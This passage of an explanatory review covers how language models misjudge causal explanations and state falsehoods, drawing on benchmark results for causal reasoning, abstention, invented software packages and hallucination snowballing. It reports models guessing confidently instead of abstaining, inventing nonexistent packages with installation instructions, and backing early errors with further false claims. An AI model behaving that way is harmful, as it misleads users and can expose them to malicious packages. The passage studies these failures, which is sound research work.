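| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 36% | 47% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 67% | 0.37 |

Errors in the answer key can't account for much of the shortfall. Two experienced teachers checked 300 of the pairs and agreed with the key on 96 per cent. Even if all their disagreements were on pairs with two true statements, about 6 per cent of those pairs would be in doubt, while Qwen3 14B got 21.5 per cent of them wrong.

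Nearly all the models rejected false statements more reliably than irrelevant reasons. Qwen3 14B rejected 94 per cent of the pairs with a false statement (other counts in the paper imply 90 per cent) and 76 per cent of those with a true but irrelevant reason. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rejection rate for pairs with a false statement rose from 82 per cent at 1.5B to 87 per cent at 72B, which suggests that the larger model knew more facts. Over the same range, the rate for irrelevant reasons fell from 83 to 66 per cent.

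The comparison is imperfect because a model can correctly reject a false reason in two ways, either as false or as irrelevant. The original exam format partly avoids this problem because the model must choose which of the four types a pair belongs to. In that format, Qwen3 32B mistook 27 per cent of the irrelevant reasons for real explanations, but only 11 per cent of the false ones.

### Whether larger models become too willing to see causes

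Liu and colleagues report that small models reject too many explanations and large ones accept too many. This describes the Llama and Qwen2.5 families fairly well. Llama 3.2 1B answered no to nearly everything, while the 70B model accepted 85 per cent of the real explanations and 36 per cent of the irrelevant reasons.

Gemma 3 4B doesn't fit the pattern. It accepted 64 per cent of the irrelevant reasons, as many as the 27B model in its family and far more than the 72B Qwen. Size doesn't predict the direction of the difference in the other families either. Qwen3 1.7B accepted more irrelevant reasons than Qwen3 32B, and the 4B Phi-4 model accepted more than the 14B one.

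The paper also concludes that greater size doesn't improve a model's ability to recognize real explanations, but its figures show that it does, up to a point. In the Llama family, the MCC rose from −0.01 at 1B to 0.38 at 8B and 0.50 at 70B. In the Qwen3 family, it rose from 0.44 at 1.7B to 0.52 at 4B, but only to 0.55 at 14B and 32B.

In a supplementary test on 400 pairs, the larger of two models answered yes more often but was almost no better at telling real explanations from irrelevant reasons. GPT-5 nano accepted 74 per cent of the real explanations and rejected 80 per cent of the irrelevant reasons, while the larger GPT-5 mini accepted 88 per cent and rejected 66 per cent. Their MCCs were almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.55. Both are small versions of GPT-5, so the result doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would score.

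A single score also hides differences between subjects. Averaged over the largest model from each of four families, the MCC was 0.53 for mathematics and 0.32 for biology. Many of the mathematical explanations aren't causal. In one, an angle measures 110 degrees because it forms a straight line with an angle of 70 degrees. A model can get such pairs right by following a rule, in this case that the two angles add up to 180 degrees. Biology has more real causes and effects, so the overall score may overstate the models' causal judgement.

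### The influence of similar wording

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model accepts irrelevant reasons because it mistakes similarity in meaning for causation. They used a separate language model to score how similar the two statements in each pair were. When a reason was true but irrelevant, the average similarity was 0.580 for the pairs that Qwen3 14B wrongly accepted and 0.547 for those it correctly rejected. Qwen3 14B also missed real explanations more often when the two statements were less similar.

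The difference is real but modest. The scores within each group vary by 0.07 to 0.08, so the groups overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a wrongly accepted pair would be more similar than a correctly rejected one only about 62 per cent of the time. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no relationship.

The study found only a correlation between similarity and errors, so the conclusion that similarity causes the errors needs an experiment. Reasons on nearly the same subject as the assertion may just be harder to judge, because they come closer to explaining it. Similarity is also a reasonable clue to whether a reason explains the assertion. In the Qwen3 14B results, the average similarity is 0.586 for real explanations and 0.555 for irrelevant reasons, so even a perfect judge would accept pairs that are more similar, on average, than those it rejects.

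In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) ran a more controlled test. They wrote pairs of questions that concern the same events but have opposite answers. For example, a monsoon increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The answer to "Will more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is therefore no, but the answer to whether the monsoon increases both is yes. They trained a model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. A model that reuses the answer to the most similar training question will get the test question wrong.

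Models trained only on the answers did poorly, and those also trained on the reasoning steps did better. Adding an irrelevant passage before the reasoning reduced the accuracy of models that wrote out their steps. The experiment supports the idea that similar wording can mislead a model, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the training questions were chosen to make similarity misleading.

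### Discrimination and response bias

Two separate things can go wrong in a yes-or-no test. Poor discrimination means that a model can't tell linked pairs from unlinked ones. Response bias means that it leans towards yes or towards no, whatever the pair. Zhao and Yan measure the second with their causal hallucination rate:

$$\text{CHR} = \text{Acc}_{\text{linked}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{unlinked}}$$

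$\text{Acc}_{\text{linked}}$ is the model's accuracy on pairs of events with a causal link, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{unlinked}}$ is its accuracy on pairs without one. A model that always answers yes has a CHR of 100 percentage points, and one that always answers no has a CHR of −100.

The test uses sentences from news stories. In one, a man argues in court that an actress should be allowed to stay at a treatment centre until a judge approves her placement. The question is whether there is a causal relationship between "argued" and "approves". Qwen2.5 1.5B answered yes, on the grounds that the argument implied the approval. But the sentence doesn't say that the judge approved the placement, let alone that the argument was the reason.

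Without special training, this model had a CHR of 83.54 and a mean accuracy of 52.97 per cent, where mean accuracy is the average of its accuracy on linked and unlinked pairs. Together, these two numbers give both accuracies:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{linked}} = 52.97 + \frac{83.54}{2} \approx 94.7, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{unlinked}} = 52.97 - \frac{83.54}{2} = 11.2$$

The model answered yes to 94.7 per cent of the linked pairs and 88.8 per cent of the unlinked ones. Linked pairs make up about 18 per cent of the test, so only about 19 per cent of its yes answers would have been correct, barely more than if it had chosen pairs at random.

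This seems to contradict CLEAR-3K, where the smallest Llama and Qwen2.5 models mostly answered no. The table compares the answers of the three models that appear in both studies. In the news test, "linked" means that a causal link exists. In CLEAR-3K, where both statements are true, it means that the reason explains the assertion.

| Model | Test | Yes to linked pairs | Yes to unlinked pairs | Difference (points) | CHR |
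|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLEAR-3K | 12% | 13% | −1 | −75 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | News events | 93.8% | 82.6% | 11 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | CLEAR-3K | 39% | 17% | 22 | −44 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | News events | 94.7% | 88.8% | 6 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLEAR-3K | 70% | 32% | 38 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | News events | 89.3% | 71.3% | 18 | 61 |

The difference between the two yes rates measures how well a model discriminates, and it is small for both of the smallest models on both tests. Their bias, however, depends on the task and reverses completely between the tests. It is therefore too general to say that small models accept almost every proposed cause, or that they reject most of them.

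The wording of the question may be one reason. Almost any two events in a sentence are related in some way, whereas CLEAR-3K tests the more specific question of whether one statement causally explains another. The answer format also differs. CLEAR-3K requires only a verdict, while the example from the news test requires an explanation first. Neither study varied these features separately, so the results can't show which one matters.

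CHR is easy to misread because of its name. A perfect model has a CHR of 0, but so does one that answers at random with equal odds of yes and no. Among the larger models that Zhao and Yan tested, GPT-4 was less biased than Llama 3.1 8B, with a CHR of 53.3 compared with 60.6, but it was worse at telling linked pairs from unlinked ones. Its yes rates for the two kinds of pair differed by 3 points, compared with 18 for the Llama model. A training method that lowers CHR has therefore improved causal judgement only if mean accuracy also rises.

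### What a yes-or-no answer can hide

The wording of an answer can matter even when a model has the relevant information. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked about cause and effect in each story. On 80 such questions, the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

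The researchers also trained a probe to predict the correct answer from the model's activations just before it replied. The probe was right at least 96.9 per cent of the time for every model. They had trained it only on stories that agree with common sense, so it couldn't have memorised the answers to stories that contradict common sense. The gap was about as large at 72B as at 0.5B.

Changing the answer format raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 26.3 per cent to 98.8 per cent. The first format asked whether one thing caused the other, and the second asked the model to choose between two options, A and B, with opposite causal directions.

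The information a probe finds may not affect the model's answer. To test this, Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that the 7B model had answered wrongly and replaced its activations at one layer with those from a matching common-sense question. The model then answered 57 per cent correctly, which suggests that the activations at that layer influence the answer. But a smaller change, made only along the direction that seemed to carry the causal information, had no reliable effect. Ding and Zhang also warn that their original probe may partly have picked up the questions' format, and that probes transferred poorly between differently worded versions of them.

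In a more controlled test, the stories made clear whether one event caused another, both had a common cause, or they merely occurred together. Qwen2.5 14B answered all the questions correctly, so it can distinguish a common cause from a direct one, at least when a short text supplies the causal structure.

A model that wrongly answers yes or no may thus still have information about the link but fail to use it in its answer. This makes little difference to the shop owner, who sees only the answer.

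### Newer models and harder evidence

Most of the models in these experiments are old by late-2026 standards. More recent tests show the same split between discrimination and bias, though the bias sometimes goes the other way. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in a type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments and gave the probability that the hypothesis was true.

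For a random pair of one true and one false hypothesis, Claude gave the true one the higher probability about 75 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74 per cent of the time. Both models could therefore tell true hypotheses from false ones to some extent. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their average squared error was no better than if they had always answered 50 per cent.

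That bias comes partly from the test. The researchers made half of the hypotheses true, but the databases they drew on are far less balanced, so low probabilities may be sensible elsewhere. When they told the models to start from 50 per cent, the probabilities became somewhat more accurate, but the models ranked the hypotheses less well. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards, using known answers, removed most of the bias but left the ranking unchanged, so the bias is easier to correct than the ranking.

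Unlike that test, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) requires models to find the evidence themselves. One part of the benchmark asks a specific question about a simulated system, such as whether one variable affects another, and lets the model run experiments to answer it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 answered all 50 such questions correctly. In a harder part, a production system such as a greenhouse or data centre has started to fail, and the model has about 25 controls and 15 experiments with which to find the cause and recommend a repair. *ACED* assigns the controls' causal roles at random, so models can't identify the cause from what would be plausible in a real greenhouse.

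A model passed a case only if its repair worked and its account of the causes was largely correct. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent, while the other nine models scored much lower. Claude's repairs worked in about 36 per cent of cases, so roughly half of its successful repairs lacked a largely correct account of the causes. No model reliably repaired systems with two independent causes.

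Chen and colleagues traced where the investigations went wrong. The weaker models often never tested a control that mattered on its own. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but missed the setting or combination that worked. Once a model had run a successful repair, it almost always recommended that repair. The leading models can therefore use good causal evidence when they have it, and their main difficulty is choosing which evidence to collect.

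### Errors that begin in a false premise

One objection to treating unsupported causal claims as a separate failure is that a model may invent a link because it lacks a fact. A model has to know how the medulla and cerebellum are connected to see that the medulla's role in coughing doesn't explain what the cerebellum does. If it wrongly believes the medulla controls the cerebellum, it could reason sensibly from that belief to the wrong answer. CLEAR-3K would count this as a missed irrelevance, although the error came from a false premise the model never stated.

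Some of the results fit this objection. The largest models had an average MCC of 0.49 on questions from grades 9 and 10 but 0.36 on those from grades 11 and 12, which demand more knowledge. *From Small to Large* also found that wrong medical answers typically contained orderly reasoning from a false premise.

Missing facts can't explain every case, however. The pill scenarios supplied all the figures the models needed, and many used invented diseases, so there were no outside facts to know. GPT-4o changed its verdict on the drink when only the name changed. In Lu and colleagues' study of software faults, misread code and faulty logic were more common than invented details.

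Even when an error begins with a false premise, correcting the premise may not be enough. If the owner tells the model that lighting can affect what customers buy, the model might attribute the increase to the new lights, still without checking the earlier Decembers.

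## Why smaller models state more falsehoods

On most tests, smaller models state more falsehoods than larger ones, partly because they know less. But a model that lacks a fact doesn't have to invent one, because it can abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. The number of falsehoods therefore depends on what a model knows and on how often it guesses:

$$F = (1-K)\times G$$

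$K$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly. $G$ is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a false answer instead of abstaining, and $F$ is the share of all questions that it answers falsely.

Suppose a small model can correctly answer 200 of 1,000 questions and a large model can correctly answer 500. The table shows how many false answers each gives if it guesses on 10 or 80 per cent of the remaining questions, assuming that every guess is wrong.

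| Model | Correct answers | Guesses when it doesn't know | False answers | Share of its answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, cautious | 200 | 10% | 80 | 29% |
| Small, guessing | 200 | 80% | 640 | 76% |
| Large, cautious | 500 | 10% | 50 | 9% |
| Large, guessing | 500 | 80% | 400 | 44% |

If both models guess equally often, the small one gives 1.6 times as many false answers. But the cautious small model gives only a fifth as many as the large model that guesses. The small model gives fewer false answers than the large one whenever it guesses less than 62.5 per cent as often (500 ÷ 800 = 0.625). The cautious small model is less useful, though, because it answers only 280 questions in all.

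### Falsehoods from true training data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pre-training leads a model to write some falsehoods even if its training data contains none. Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the same source as the training data, so they are all true, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to count a statement as true if its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible falsehoods. Then

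$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|V|$ is the number of possible true statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's own text that lies above the threshold.

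The model can make two kinds of mistake on the test, and both imply that it writes falsehoods. Suppose it accepts a fifth of all falsehoods. Each has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least a fifth of what the model writes. Now suppose it rejects a fifth of the true statements. If the model is well calibrated, about a fifth of what it writes lies below the threshold. True statements below the threshold make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of everything the model writes, so the rest of that fifth is false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

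A question about a person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.3 per cent. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10 per cent of the statements on the test, at least 19.7 per cent of the birthdays it writes are wrong.

The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it always writes "I don't know". Such a model's output is so unlike real text that $\delta$ is large, and the lower limit on its error rate drops to zero or below. Pre-training rewards a model for matching real text, which tends to keep $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination inevitable only for base models, because later training can teach a model to abstain.

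For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how many the training data leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates them from the facts that appear exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier lower limit of this kind, which Kalai and colleagues extended to cover questions and abstention. In their idealised setting, the following holds for any training method with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

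$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the share of the $N$ training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the data. The smallest number of wrong answers to any question, $\min_c |E_c|$, is 364 for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 20 per cent and there are a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated base model answers at least about 19 per cent of the questions falsely. With only a million examples, the third term subtracts about 12 points, so the guaranteed minimum is much lower.

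The falsehoods come from facts the model has never seen, so the result would hold even if the model memorised every fact it had seen only once.

This formula doesn't depend on model size. A larger model trained on the same data lacks the same birthdays, so it can't do better than this limit unless it abstains more. Size can matter for facts and patterns that are in the data, because a small model may fail to learn them. Kalai and colleagues call this the problem of poor models. Their example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability in both sentences. If the two are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

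Modern small models don't have such a crude limit, but they have fewer parameters to store what they learn, which fits their weakness on single facts in *From Small to Large*. Large models can also perform poorly, however. DeepSeek-V3, with about 600B parameters, miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which is about the same size but reasons step by step, counts letters reliably.

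### Scores that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose telling the model in advance what a wrong answer will cost. If the penalty is $t/(1-t)$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score of a guess is

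$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and guessing pays only if the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, shows how accuracy can hide guessing. It compares two of the company's "mini" models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

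| Model | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

Leading models also guess too much. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the scoring was equivalent to a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four scored worse than a model that never answers. The researchers also made each model abstain whenever two of its answers disagreed. With ordinary scoring, this reduced both its false answers and its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

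These results show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but they don't prove that the scores cause models to guess. Developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models guess at very different rates. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions even though most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

A small model may even be able to identify its limits more easily. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

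### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge and guessing separately, using 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models work without search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another language model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

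The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. Correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate is therefore $G$, the tendency to give a false answer when the model doesn't have the right one, and multiplying it by the share of questions not answered correctly gives $F$. The last column of the table contains the results of that multiplication. The GPT-5.5 scores come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, an article about that model's release.

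| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer false answers, because it answered more questions correctly. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate is 86 per cent, but only about 39 per cent of its answers were false, leaving aside partially correct ones.

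Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's main lines of models and Opus is much larger, though the company doesn't publish their parameter counts. Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as Opus, but it also gave fewer false ones, like the cautious small model in the invented example. However, about 58 per cent of the answers Haiku did give were false, compared with 46 per cent for Opus. The two models also come from different releases, so their training may explain part of the difference in caution.

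In September 2026, the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* showed the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A rate that low means the model almost never gives a false answer, but it doesn't show that the model can answer many questions correctly. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, has a similar weakness. It subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones, so a model that never answers scores 0, which would have ranked fourth among 36 models when the benchmark came out.

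The leading models of late 2026 also differ widely in how often they guess. On the updated question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68 per cent and an index of 46, which implies false answers to about 22 per cent of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's index of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply that it answered fewer questions correctly, about 59 per cent, but only about 5 per cent falsely.

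Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany its models, also suggest that both knowledge and training affect how often a model states falsehoods. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model answered about 70 per cent of the questions correctly on two factual benchmarks, and gives a figure of 6.5 per cent for Haiku 4.5. Mythos is newer as well as larger, so the gap reflects both size and progress in training. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model in the same line.

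### Large and small models from the same family

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, including several pairs from the same family, on random subjects from Wikidata, a public database. One question asks for a roughly 200-word overview of the actor Robin Williams, including his occupation, birthplace and children.

An automatic check first compares the answer with an encyclopedia description to see whether the model recognised the subject. If so, a second check looks for the three requested facts. The first check agreed with human judgement 79 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent.

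Among the models with 8B to 32B parameters, 54.75 per cent of answers failed the first check, compared with 11.91 per cent among the larger proprietary models. Errors of detail fell much less, from about 52 to 27 per cent. Robertson and colleagues conclude that larger models are good at recognising what a question is about but still struggle with precise facts.

The figures for detail are hard to interpret. They include omissions as well as falsehoods, because a missing fact counts as an error. The second check also covers only the subjects that a model recognised. Larger models recognise more subjects, probably including more obscure ones, so they may have to supply harder facts. If so, the figures understate how much larger models improve on smaller ones.

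Because the two groups also differ in developer, age and training, the table compares models within families. "Not recognised" means the model answered but failed the first check.

| Model | Abstained | Not recognised, out of answers given | Not recognised, out of all questions | Details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 30% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 11% | 7% | 27% |
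| gpt-oss 20B | 56% | 50% | 22% | 52% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 39% | 23% | 14% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 22% | 22% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 4% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 7% | 24% |

The two GPT-4.1 models almost never abstained, so a difference in willingness to guess can't explain the gap between them. The smaller one failed to recognise twice as many subjects because it knew less. In the GPT-5 pair, the smaller model, GPT-5 mini, misidentified fewer of all the subjects it was asked about than GPT-5 did, because it abstained on half of the questions.

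Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two small models from different developers, show the effect of guessing when knowledge is equal. Each recognised 38.8 per cent of the subjects. Llama abstained on 31.2 per cent and misidentified 30 per cent, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5 per cent and misidentified 58.7 per cent.

The Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss pairs come closest to holding training fixed, since each pair belongs to a single release and the gpt-oss models share a training recipe. OpenAI has disclosed less about how it trained the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models, so the smaller and larger versions may differ in more than size. Training can make a large difference even between models of almost the same size. Llama 3.3 70B failed to recognise the subject in 27 per cent of its answers, while Qwen2.5 72B failed in 55 per cent.

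### Requests for things that do not exist

Knowing more facts helps less when the right response is to say that something doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 impossible programming requests. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in a stream of any length, using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible package (ready-made code downloaded from a public registry), library or feature that doesn't exist. The table shows how often the models went along with the request and invented something.

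| Model size | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The 85 per cent figure applies only to JavaScript and Rust packages. The largest models invented something on 50 per cent of the requests for Python packages and 15 per cent of those for Java features.

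Textbooks repeat the famous impossibility results many times, so a larger model has a good chance of learning them. But hardly any text mentions that the JavaScript package `dotenv-vault-lite` doesn't exist. To recognize this, a model would need either to know the whole registry, which had about 3.4 million packages in January 2025, or to treat an unfamiliar name as a reason for doubt. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671B parameters, wrote installation instructions and a security tip for the package. This is dangerous because an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code.

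The models were better at detecting requests that looked wrong, and detected a misspelled package name 86 per cent of the time. They complied with 64 per cent of requests that began "For our internal docs", compared with 43 per cent of those that began "I'm learning" and named a programming language. Wording can therefore affect how likely a model is to fabricate an answer, even if its knowledge stays the same.

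Comparing the size groups overstates the effect of size, because the models up to 7B all date from 2023 or 2024, and those of 80B and above from 2025 or 2026. Dasu and colleagues consider the gpt-oss pair their cleanest comparison. Each model invented something on 46 per cent of all requests. The 120B model did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26 per cent against 30 for the smaller model) and no better on plausible inventions (80 against 79). It did clearly better in *KGHaluBench*, but the subjects there were real, so stored knowledge could help.

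In the same data, however, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B invented something on 69 per cent of the requests and the 32B version on 37 per cent, although both date from 2024. The gpt-oss tie may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of size in general. The larger gpt-oss model has more than five times as many parameters as the smaller one but uses only about 1.4 times as many for each token.

Models also invent packages when nobody has suggested a name. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, asked 11 models for code or libraries in three programming languages, mostly for ordinary tasks such as connecting to a database. The share of requests that led to at least one invented package tended to fall with model size (correlation −0.54, across models from 7B to about 200B). The reported significance (p = 0.001) is too optimistic because it treats each model's three languages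 as separate evidence. But when each model's rates are averaged so that it counts only once, the correlation is still negative, at −0.67.

The models built on Llama 3.1 don't follow this trend:

| Model | Size | Requests with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 22.8% |
| Dracarys | 70B | 12.8% |
| Nemotron | 70B | 1.8% |

The original 70B Llama model invented packages more often than the original 8B model. Dracarys and Nemotron are versions of the 70B model that other companies trained further. Among the 70B models, the rate ranged from 1.8 to 22.8 per cent, a wider gap than the one between the original 8B and 70B models.

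Dasu and colleagues recommend that coding tools check package names against the registries for models of every size. This would catch many of the invented names, but not all. In 18 per cent of the cases involving plausible but nonexistent things, the model attached the fictional name to code that used only real packages and features and would run.

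## How one early error spreads through an explanation

A false statement can affect the rest of an explanation, because the model computes every later token from the text so far. Suppose a model wrongly begins its answer to the shop owner with "Yes". In ordinary writing, reasons in favour usually follow a "yes", so the model will probably give some. Those reasons can be fluent even though the answer is wrong, because fluency depends mostly on the last few words.

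### Errors a model can recognise

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of hallucination snowballing, in which a model justifies an early mistake with further false claims. In one example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the false factorisation 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no.

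The study gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, American senators and flight connections. Over 95 per cent of the answers began with "Yes" or "No", before the model had written any working. Testing whether a large number is prime takes more steps than a model can carry out while computing one token, so the first word was often wrong. The model then wrote false claims to support that answer. When the researchers asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. These rates may be somewhat too high, because a model that tends to answer "no" would also reject false claims.

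Snowballing can also happen when the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 wrong answers to obscure factual questions, each with at least one further claim built on the first error. They replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. When asked separately, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly.

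The drop is hard to interpret because the researchers had selected answers in which further claims followed the error. A rewritten continuation would therefore probably have contained fewer errors regardless of what they inserted.

### Disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined what happens in the tokens after a false claim begins. The method compares a model with a stronger one, called the oracle. For each token $x$ that could come next, the disagreement is

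$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the model's probability for the token and $p_O$ is the oracle's, given the same text. A positive value means that the model gives the token a higher probability than the oracle does. Averaging over the tokens the model might choose, weighted by its own probabilities, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}$$

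Bias is the average disagreement, and risk is how much the disagreement varies across possible tokens. Every average of squares splits this way, so the equation is a definition rather than a finding.

Suppose a model completes "Sales rose because of" and gives "lighting" and "Christmas" 50 per cent each, while the oracle gives them 10 and 90 per cent. The disagreement is 1.61 for "lighting" and −0.59 for "Christmas", so the squared bias is 0.26 and the risk is 1.21. If the oracle had also given each word 50 per cent, the squared bias and the risk would both be zero. The model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, is the same in both cases because entropy depends only on the model's probabilities.

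The variance includes a term, $\mathrm{Var}[\log p_M]$, that depends only on the model, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that no part of the risk can be determined from the model alone is too strong. The total and the bias do both require an oracle.

The main measurements come from Qwen3 models writing long factual answers to prompts from LongFact++. A Claude model with web search marked each claim as supported or unsupported. The table shows what happened around the first unsupported claim in answers by Qwen3 8B, with the 14B model as the oracle. The half-life is the number of tokens before half of the temporary increase disappears.

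| Qwen3 8B | Just before the claim | At its first token | After settling | Half-life (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own uncertainty | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Average disagreement | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Spread of disagreement (square root of risk) | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

The model's uncertainty rises when the false claim begins and falls almost at once, while its disagreement with the oracle takes longer to fade. All four models, from 0.6B to 8B, show this pattern. The risk has a half-life of only three to five tokens, although Chakrabarti describes it as persistent. In all four, the spread settled within 10 per cent of its earlier level.

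These results depend on the choice of oracle. Disagreement here is measured against another model rather than the truth, and about 19 per cent of Qwen3 14B's own claims were unsupported at the start of its answers. Chakrabarti repeated the analysis with Qwen3 32B and with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from another developer. The model's own uncertainty still faded fastest, but with DeepSeek-V3 as the oracle, the average half-lives of the two disagreement measures fell to between 1 and 2 tokens, and the spread no longer outlasted the average.

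### Reducing the risk

To test whether risk causes later errors, Chakrabarti changed the models' probabilities while they were writing. Whenever the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, the method replaced the model's probabilities for two tokens with

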